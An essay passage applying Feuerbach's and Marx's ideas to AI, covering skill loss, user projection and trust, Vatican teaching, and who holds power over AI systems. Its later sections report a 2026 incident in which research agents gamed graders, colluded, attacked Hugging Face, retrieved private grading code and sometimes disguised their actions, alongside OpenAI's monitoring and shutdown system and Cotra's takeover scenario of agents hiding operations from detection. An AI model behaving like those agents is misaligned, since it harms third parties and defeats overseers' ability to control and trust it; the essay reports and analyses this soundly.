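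In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and it averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the others. Within the AI group, those who asked the assistant to explain things learned much more than those who let it write the code.

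Wu and colleagues (2025) report four online experiments with more than 3,500 people in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Some participants used AI for a first task, such as writing an email, while others worked alone. Everyone then did a different task alone. The AI users did better on the first task but not on the second, and they found the second task more boring and less interesting in itself than the people who had worked alone on both. This resembles Marx's claim that work becomes merely a means, but the effect appeared within a single session, and nobody knows how long it would last.

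AI can also make people more skilled. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 Harvard physics students. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The teachers had designed it to lead students through a problem one step at a time instead of giving them the solution.

Together these studies suggest that people lose skill when the system does the part they would otherwise practice, and gain it when the system makes them practice. None of the studies tested the inverse relation, which would require giving people weaker and stronger systems and comparing the losses. A stronger system leaves more room for both outcomes, because the same program could be better both at doing people's work for them and at teaching them to do it.

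The inverse relation is therefore unproven for users as a group, but it is a reasonable worry about particular skills. The worry is most serious for doctors and others who must still be able to do the job when the machine is off. Losing a minor skill, such as formatting footnotes, matters little to most people.

### Could losing the work set people free?

An optimist can accept all the evidence of loss and welcome the loss. On this view, Marx was wrong to think that productive labor is what is essential about human beings. People came to admire themselves for working because they had to work to survive. But they have always given up old skills as they made better tools. As AI takes over the mechanical parts of thinking and writing, people can discover that these skills were never what mattered about being human. They will have more time for love, play, beauty and whatever they want to create.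 They lose something, and it may hurt, but humanity as a whole is better off.

Losing a skill does not always harm the person who loses it. Klenk also notes that generative AI may reduce alienation by taking over tedious tasks, and asks which parts of creative and intellectual work are valuable in themselves. Nieto, who is much more critical of the companies, thinks that language models could take over routine writing and leave people more time for reflection and cooperation, if society planned for it.

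The optimist is a little unfair to Marx, who thought people realize themselves through free, conscious activity rather than through productivity itself. Writing a poem or playing with a child can count as that kind of activity. The weaver in the mill is extremely productive, but her work isn't free. In *Capital*, Marx even came close to the optimist's position, writing that freedom begins where necessary work ends. The optimist and the 1844 Marx disagree about whether necessary work can itself be worth doing. Marx thought it could, and the cello maker presumably agrees.

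It is also suspicious to call each ability inessential once a computer has it, because by that standard people can never lose anything essential. The optimist can avoid this problem by saying in advance what matters and admitting that machines may learn to do it too. Computers have played better chess than people for decades, and people still enjoy chess. An activity worth doing for its own sake doesn't lose its point because something else does it better. This reply works well for the retired chemist, provided some students still want to ask her. It doesn't help a translator who loved translating but could do it all day only because clients paid for it.

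The most important thing the optimist leaves out is income. A dishwasher saves a family an hour every evening, but when a hotel buys one, the man who used to wash its dishes loses his wages along with eight hours of work a day.

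## Projected human qualities and real machine abilities

A dishwashing machine can replace a hotel worker even though nobody thinks the machine is wise. A chatbot also does real work, but many people talk to it as if someone were there, and some trust it as they would a sage. Feuerbach's theory that people revere their own qualities in a separate being may explain this trust, but not the chatbot's ability to do the work.

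### The Vatican on idolatry

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, makes an argument near its end that Feuerbach would have recognized. Scripture forbids people to put something they have made in God's place, and the psalms ridicule idols for having mouths but not speaking. AI speaks, or seems to, so it may be more seductive than a statue. But it is only "a pale reflection of humanity", because people design it, train it on human material and keep it running with their labor. People who look up to it as a greater being are therefore worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work."

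Feuerbach would have objected that the Vatican makes an exception for its own God. The Vatican can fairly reply that only unbelievers think people made God, while everyone agrees that people built AI systems. The premise that Feuerbach struggled to prove about God, that people made him, is therefore beyond dispute for AI.

But "enslaved" can mean two things. A man who can't choose a job or a wife without asking a chatbot is enslaved by his reverence for it, and he would be free if he lost that reverence. A city whose water supply depends on software that nobody can safely switch off is also enslaved, even if everyone there despises the software. The passage on idolatry describes the first kind of enslavement. The Vatican acknowledges dangers of the second kind elsewhere in the note, where it says that AI's possible threat to humanity's survival deserves serious attention. But it supports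 the charge of idolatry with a verse from the Book of Wisdom, which says that the maker of an idol is better than the idol because he has life. That is a good reason not to worship a machine, but it doesn't show that the maker is stronger than the machine.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, chose his name partly because Leo XIII had confronted the Industrial Revolution. He has kept some of this argument but changed its emphasis. His *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (January 2026) criticized "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an all-knowing friend and an "oracle". He wrote that people who replace human relationships with AI systems surround themselves with "a world of mirrors" in which everything is made in their image and likeness. The phrase "image and likeness" comes from Genesis, and Feuerbach had already reversed it to say that people make God in their own image. Leo's concern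 is that lonely users never meet anyone unlike themselves, which is a different problem from the low self-regard of Feuerbach's monks.

In August, Leo raised the more practical question of whether people will be able to control these machines. In an address to scholars of public administration, *Audience with members of the "Institut International des Sciences Administratives"* (2026), he also asked whether humankind might become "a victim of its own inventions". He complained that a few powerful companies hold the technology and that states struggle to regulate it. He quoted his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which defends a slower adoption of AI as a form of care for the human family. Rothschild (2026), in *Pope*, reports that the encyclical also calls for people to "disarm" AI so that it doesn't dominate humanity. Neither the January message nor the August address accuses anyone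 of idolatry. A person can fall victim to an invention without admiring it, so Feuerbach's theory doesn't cover the August question.

In September, Leo came close to Feuerbach's inverse relation. He told French leaders that while people attribute intelligence to computers, "we struggle to recognize the inalienable dignity of human persons." The two may well occur together, but he gave no evidence that one causes the other, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as *more* essential to being human. That isn't the same as respecting human dignity, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that praise for machines must lower people.

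### Engineers who expect to build a god

Some people in the AI industry use religious language approvingly. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote a godhead based on AI. He told *Wired* in 2017 that a machine a billion times smarter than the smartest human would effectively be a god, though not in the sense of making lightning. He hoped it would see people as its elders and take care of them. Levandowski is an unusual case, but Elon Musk said in 2023 that Google's co-founder Larry Page, by then his former friend and a rival, had wanted to create a "digital god".

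In Feuerbach's account, religious believers only imagine a being with unlimited human qualities. Levandowski proposes to build one, so pointing out that his god is a human creation is no objection to his plan. Whether he can build it is an engineering question.

His hope that the machine will look after its elders is much closer to projection. He has a reason to expect great intelligence, because engineers are working on it, but intelligence alone wouldn't make the machine kind. Somebody would have to work out how to build kindness too, and his expectation of it comes from the older idea of God.

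### What users believe and when they defer

Surveys suggest that many ordinary users attribute some kind of inner life to chatbots. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could have experiences. About two thirds thought it at least slightly possible, and people who used ChatGPT more often tended to attribute more to it. The standard was low, because any answer above the bottom of the scale counted. Someone who sees a small chance that a chatbot feels something is hardly worshipping it, and may simply be cautious.

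What people hear about these systems also affects which mental capacities they attribute to them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment with 470 people, some of whom watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than the other groups. A few minutes of video increased what people projected onto the models, whereas Feuerbach thought that believers project by necessity and without knowing it. Part of the projection therefore comes from whoever makes the videos, and a company that sells companionship has a motive to make them.

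It matters to Feuerbach's argument whether people obey the mind they imagine. Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Fleming tested this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). They asked 410 people to rate a model's mental capacities, then gave them a decision task in which they could change their answers after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took more of its advice. Those who thought it more conscious did not take more, and those who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, took somewhat less.

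The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that persuading people that chatbots have no feelings may not reduce deference. The users who took the most advice were those who believed in the model's ability, and that belief may be correct.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied more than 2,000 conversations. A model's apparent competence predicted how much people trusted it but not how human it seemed. Warmth and cognitive empathy, meaning an apparent grasp of what the user was thinking and feeling, predicted both. These effects were stronger for personal subjects, such as relationship advice, than for factual ones. Someone who asks a model about a failing marriage may therefore trust it partly because it seems to care.

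The finding closest to Feuerbach's idea of projection concerns flattery rather than consciousness. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an issue of Clark's newsletter (2025), summarizes research at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon on flattery by 11 AI models. The models endorsed what users had done 50 percent more often than people did. When an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models still found the user not at fault 51 percent of the time. The researchers then had people read flattering or unflattering answers, or discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model. After flattery, people were surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers about 9 percent better.

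Suppose a man has quarreled with his sister and asks a chatbot who was right. The chatbot repeats his own opinion in a calm, reasonable tone, and he takes this as independent confirmation. Like Feuerbach's believer, he submits to something of his own without recognizing it. Exposing the projection could help in this case, because he might call his sister if he knew how often the model takes the user's side.

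### Abilities that survive disbelief

On Feuerbach's account, a god has power only through its believers, so it would lose all its power in a village where everyone stopped believing in it. A language model, however, would still have all its abilities if the villagers stopped believing in it.

A mathematical counterexample can be clear evidence of a real machine ability, because people can check it without trusting whoever found it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains the Jacobian conjecture, which the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller expanded into its current form in 1939. It concerns polynomial functions, which move points in space using formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squashes space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant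 is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can always move every point back to where it started. In 2026 the AI model Fable helped find a polynomial function that meets this condition but can't be reversed in this way.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. A skeptic can verify it without deciding whether Fable understands algebra. She can calculate the Jacobian determinant, then confirm that the function sends two different points to the same place and therefore has no inverse.

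According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI first announced on a press call that an internal model had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It later published the proof, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested. People who relied on the announcement may have credited the model with too much, but the proof showed what the model had done.

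Feuerbach could reply that this ability is human too, because people wrote the mathematics from which the model learned. That explains where the ability came from, but "a pale reflection of humanity" describes the Jacobian result poorly, because for 87 years nobody had a counterexample that the model could have copied.

In a footnote to *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican allows for impressive results from machines by granting them "calculative thinking" while reserving critical and creative thought for human beings. This distinction fails if finding the counterexample took creativity. If it took only calculation, then calculation can settle famous open problems, and the claim that machines can only calculate is less reassuring.

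According to another footnote, even an AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature", meaning roughly that performing the functions of a mind doesn't amount to having one. This claim is harder to refute, because it is about what performance leaves out, and so no performance could disprove it. For the same reason, it gives no information about what a machine can do, since a system with no inner life might still design a drug or break into a bank.

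Exposing a projection therefore helps only to the extent that a system's power depends on belief, and only if it changes the minds of the people whose belief gives the system that power. Suppose a town council lets a chatbot decide which of two schools to close because the members think it is wise and impartial. If someone shows them that it repeated the mayor's memo in a confident tone, they can take the decision back, and the chatbot no longer has any power over the schools. But if a bank uses a model to decide on loans, an applicant it rejects still won't get a loan by deciding that the model is worthless. It would help him only if the bank stopped believing in the model. And if a criminal uses a model to find a security hole in a school's computer network, the hole will still be there whatever anyone believes about the model.

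### Jack Clark's "real and mysterious creature"

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Fable. In October 2025 he published a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley, in which he remembered being afraid that shapes in his bedroom at night were creatures. When he turned on the light, he saw only a lampshade or a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find they are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine."

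Clark gives reasons for what sounds like a confession of projection by someone who helps to build the object. He says AI systems are more like something grown than made, because engineers set up the starting conditions and get a result that is too complex for them to have designed and that they don't fully understand. He also cites rising signs of "situational awareness" in his company's newest model, which sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. He compares this to a hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer.

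Skeptics have a good answer to Clark's comparison with a talking hammer. A hammer is only steel and wood, so it would be astonishing if one talked. But a language model's training text includes stories about machines that wake up, so it should be expected to produce some sentences about being a machine. Skeptics can also point to a video game boat that Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described in 2016. The program controlling the boat was supposed to win a race, but it learned to score more points by circling back to the same barrel, crashing and catching fire each time. Clark says the boat "was willing" to keep setting itself on fire, but nobody supposes that it wanted anything. If a simple program can behave in ways its designers didn't intend, their surprise at a larger one isn't evidence that it is a creature.

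Clark's treatment of his opponents is the weakest part of the talk. He says many people "desperately want to believe" that AI is only a pile of clothes, and that some spend a lot of money persuading others of it. This may be true, but a belief can be both comforting and correct. Skeptics make the same mistake when they dismiss Clark because his company gains from making its product sound powerful. Clark also says the light is on, while admitting that nobody can fully explain what it shows.

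People who find his description accurate can point out that the word "machine" also misleads. It suggests something that does what its builder intended, like a dishwasher, but AI agents have already acted against their instructions. Marginal Revolution's *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025) takes Clark's message to be that people are growing intelligent systems too complex for them to understand, which can be true even if those systems have no inner life. Situational awareness also matters without an inner life. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the test is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

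Some would say that an AI system may really have experiences. Learning to talk from human beings doesn't rule this out, since every child does it. But the claim needs evidence besides what the system says, because a system trained on human writing would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

In a preamble, Clark says it is "not load-bearing" for him whether AI systems are truly self-aware. He would be equally afraid whether their behavior came from self-awareness or from an odd imitation of a person. The Vatican could accept most of that reasoning, since a system that is only functional can still behave in ways nobody expected.

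His description is therefore partly accurate and partly projection. Replacing "creature" with "a system that nobody fully understands or can reliably predict" helps separate the two. His account of how engineers grow such systems still makes sense, and so does his fear. His hope that people will "make peace with it" does not, because people can make peace only with something that has interests of its own. His remark that a future system might think about how it "might want to be designed" also stops making sense, unless "want" means only that the system would act to bring some design about. Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary object rather than a creature could still support his request that the public make companies like his share data on jobs and child safety and publish details about systems that don't behave as intended.

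## Whether owners, institutions or AI systems hold the power

Marx asked who the worker's alien product belongs to, and argued that only another human being could be the power behind it. A language model legally belongs to a company, even if nobody fully understands the model, and that company or a larger one owns the computers. It is harder to say who or what holds the power, because competition may leave the owner little choice about how to use the model, and the model may not do what the owner chooses.

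### The owners

*The Fetishism of AI* (2026), by the sociologist John Bellamy Foster, makes the Marxist case that the owners hold the power. It first appeared in Monthly Review, the socialist magazine Foster edits. Foster relies heavily on Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who calls AI "a registry of power". She thinks people who expect AI to solve every problem and people who fear it above everything else both make the mistake of treating it as a force of its own. She would rather ask whom the systems serve.

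Foster argues that a handful of companies hold the power. Combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta rose from $150 billion in 2022 to $360 billion in 2025, and they planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The knowledge in the models comes from the past intellectual work of society as a whole, but these companies decide what to use it for.

Spending on this scale shows who can afford to build AI, but not necessarily who controls it. Another of Foster's examples is more relevant to control. In 2017 the US Defense Department set up a project to search drone videos with AI, and Google won the first contract. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company cancel it. According to Foster, Google changed the subject from whether AI should be used in war to whether it might kill people *incorrectly*. He leaves out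 that Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. The employees had no right to decide how their product was used, but they had some influence because the company needed them.

The best evidence of the owners' control is that they can turn the systems off. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every job the company's research models run and can stop any of them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

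1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks to generate more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

All this finishes within 35 seconds of the stop instruction. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back.

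The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that an earlier alert had not led to the expected stop. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate procedures for the models it offers to the public. But the company has shown it can stop more than a single job. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

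OpenAI also largely decides when it has to stop. In its Preparedness Framework, it promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts thought the company might already have reached that level in July. The article notes that the framework is voluntary, although European law requires the leading AI companies to adopt such a policy.

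Courts may also hold the owners responsible. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. But people can be responsible for things they don't control. A farmer, for example, may have to pay for the damage when his dam bursts. The suit supports the view that owners hold the power only if OpenAI could have prevented the attack, which is what California has to prove.

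Some Marxists argue that the owners do not hold the power. In *AI is Capital*, Dean (2026) writes that people who talk to a language model are talking to capital, which she calls "an acephalous process of accumulation", or a headless one. Her view is closer to Marx's third manuscript, where an inhuman power rules the capitalists too. If Dean is right, replacing the people who run AI companies would change little, because their successors would face the same pressure to accumulate.

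### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how such pressure could cause people to lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power. They start from the fact that economies and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without intending to, because institutions need them to do the work.

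Kulveit and his colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it mostly for their own benefit, and the customer can pay because she too does work that somebody wants. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national output pays for labor. If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, the customer will lose her wages, and producers will have less reason to care what she wants.

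Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and may go out of business. People will also have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes it more likely that AI will take those jobs. Changes in one institution then affect the others. Companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' goodwill.

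The mill owner's looms would earn nothing without weavers, which gave the weavers an advantage that this process would remove. Marx's hope that workers could free themselves depended on that advantage. Kulveit and his colleagues make the same point about history's worst regimes, which still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people becoming weaker because nobody needs them to produce, whereas workers in the 1844 manuscripts become weaker by producing for capital.

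States also treat people well for reasons other than needing them, though. Norway's government receives enormous revenues from oil, which takes relatively few people to extract, and it still answers to its voters. Norway was a working democracy before anyone found the oil. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their example doesn't show what would happen if the state didn't need them at all. But it suggests that laws and habits can outlast some of the economic reasons for them, and that it matters whether people establish them beforehand.

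### Who receives the income from AI

The most direct objection is that somebody will own the AI systems and receive the income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, accepts that people may stop earning wages. But it argues that if AI systems aren't paid, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, so humans as a group will be as rich compared with AI as they ever were.

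Suppose a town has 100 households that earn equal wages, and 10 of them also own all the businesses. AI then triples the town's income and replaces every worker. The town votes for a 20 percent tax and divides the revenue among the other 90 households.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 0 |
| Income from property | 40 | 300 |
| Ten owning households, after tax | 46 | 240 |
| Ninety other households, after tax | 54 | 60 |
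| AI systems | 0 | 0 |

No AI system owns anything, so the objection holds for the town as a whole. The ninety households are 11 percent better off, but their share of income has fallen from 54 to 20 percent, and they now depend entirely on the tax. If the owners get it repealed, the households can't strike, because they have no jobs. While the tax lasts, they are in what Kulveit and his colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even their basic needs.

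The notes accept most of this but describe it as a concentration of power among human beings, not the disempowerment of all of them. Even if AI systems earned wages, they would probably earn little, since companies can make more of them quickly, and governments could tax their earnings. The author also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete until they had all lost control. With truthful AI advisers, they would know what was coming, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The author guesses that a world in which everyone loses power, even though engineers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what people want, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

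This argument is strong for owners who know what they own and can direct it, but an owner can receive the income without directing anything. Suppose one of the ten households retires and leaves its AI systems to decide what to build and which companies to buy. The household gets richer every year without knowing how its money is being used. Kulveit and his colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and at too large a scale, for people to oversee them closely. If those systems represent the household's interests badly, its wealth may gradually go to purposes no human chose. The notes concede this could happen, but only if the AI is somewhat misaligned.

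The notes also develop the best version of the theory they criticize. In it, about twenty companies build advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Slightly misaligned systems are more profitable, so people use them and come to believe whatever justifies doing so. Some decide that an AI system's own projects are as good a use of resources as any. Others prefer systems that play down the danger. A sensible minority objects, but it also starts fewer AI companies, so its share of the economy shrinks. The notes describe this version as more convincing than expected. It is coherent but requires a great many people to ignore their own interests for years.

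Events in 2026 support the claim about competition better than the claim that institutions no longer need people. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab should keep scaling up its models at maximum speed. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same day that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarizes Pachocki's position as saying that OpenAI will hold back alone if it has to, but can't solve the problem alone. By December the company was proposing common rules requiring every lab to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing an agreed limit. It argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

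OpenAI is like a mill owner who would like to slow his looms but can't afford to while his rivals run theirs at full speed. It also has an obvious interest in describing its situation that way. By its own account, it lost something by pausing for eleven days in September, but it stayed in business. Competition limits what the owners can do, but the decision is still theirs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is convincing about most people, who live mainly by their work, but much less convincing about the owners, unless the AI systems they rely on have aims of their own or serve them badly.

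### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and intended each to work alone. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

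Many of the agents had tasks that an oversight had made impossible, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check their method, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added that check. The agents were trying to satisfy a judge they had imagined, as believers do in Feuerbach's account of religion.

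Some of the agents' behavior looks like more than a malfunction. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. At least one agent declined to take part, describing another agent's plan as malicious in a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

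On the other hand, the agents were all pursuing a good score, which was the goal OpenAI had given them. A commenter on the investigator Ajeya Cotra's post about the attack suggested that they were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had given a similar explanation for a different set of failures, stating that persistent models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. On this account, the agents disobeyed OpenAI only in the means they used to pursue its goal.

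Marx's third condition for an alien power doesn't depend on this dispute. The product must be independent of its maker's will, but it needn't have a will of its own, and the weaver's cloth had none. The agents met the condition for those few days because they did what OpenAI had tried to prevent.

The agents' power over their makers is more doubtful. Hugging Face, the main victim, hadn't made these agents. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company's models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. In a later episode, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in a newsletter, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. METR also found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, an agent had disguised what it was doing, always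 on a small scale. These agents briefly had some power over what their makers could see. But the attack wound down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons METR doesn't know. The mill owner's power over the weaver lasted much longer, continuing from week to week.

The evidence warrants caution, partly because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. METR also had to use AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts, and its data is missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

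The incident was a failure of control, but calling it only that would wrongly imply that a system must want power before it can be dangerous. The escape of a bacterium that eats a town's water pipes would also be a failure of control, though the bacterium doesn't want power. The danger depends on what the system can do and how long it takes someone to stop it. On average, the agents posted about five messages or files every 35 seconds. If OpenAI had been able to stop them that quickly after the first few hours, the attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have happened. But someone would have had to notice first, and the agents used their message board for days.

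Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, was much more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the cheating AI developers had reported six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She describes how the rest might happen. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. They bring newer models into the operation while the company hands over more of its work. By the time anyone finds out, governments and armies may depend on the same systems. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

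The percentage means little, since nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. Agents that can hide an operation also won't necessarily try to. But her account explains how a brief loss of control could become lasting power. At each stage, people keep supplying computers and delegating work, as Kulveit and his colleagues expect whole societies to do. According to OpenAI's figures for September, agents accounted for about three quarters of workdays at the company. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's, but as the agents' share grows, a company that can stop them in 35 seconds may come to depend on them too much to leave them off.

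In 2026, then, the owners of AI systems had power over the systems' makers all year, while the systems themselves had it only for short periods. The owners used their power under competitive pressure, which they complained about and could partly resist.

### Belief, compliance and maintenance

God, capital and AI can all seem to be powers that people made and then became subject to. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would be left of each if everyone stopped believing in it, complying with it, or maintaining the machines.

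| If everyone stopped | God, on Feuerbach's account | Capital | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing | Nothing would remain | Most of its power, while people still obeyed | Their abilities, but not the influence that rests on trust |
| Complying | The idea, and perhaps guilt | Idle looms and worthless deeds | Systems already running, for a time |
| Maintaining the machines | Everything | Claims to land and money | Almost nothing |

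The mill owner's power depends on what people do, not on what the weaver thinks of it. If every weaver stayed at home and no constable would defend the mill, the owner would still have his looms, but nobody would obey him. A single weaver who stays at home just loses her job, so the weavers have to act together.

AI systems depend less than capital on the cooperation of the people they affect. The agents didn't need Hugging Face's consent, and a model that has already learned from translators' work will keep translating even if they all go on strike. The owners still need the cooperation of other people, including customers, engineers and the officials who enforce their contracts. But when an AI system takes over someone's job, that person has less power to pressure the owners by refusing to work.

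AI depends on physical upkeep much more than God or capital does. Data centers need electricity and cooling, and according to Crawford, the specialized chips generally last only one or two years in use. In *The Fetish of Autonomy*, Kirk objects to the image of AI as a force that no longer needs human labor, since today's systems can't function without that labor. If everyone who does this work stopped, even the most capable model would be useless almost at once, whereas an escaped bacterium would keep growing without human help.

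That difference is real, but it may not last. Machines that could run power stations and make chips without human help would be much more like the bacterium. Even before then, shutting the machines down would require people in several countries to act together, and each company would have a reason to leave its own machines on. People would also have to do without the work the machines were doing. A hospital that has let its night pharmacists go because a model checks the prescriptions can still unplug the model, but it would need someone else to check the prescriptions that night.
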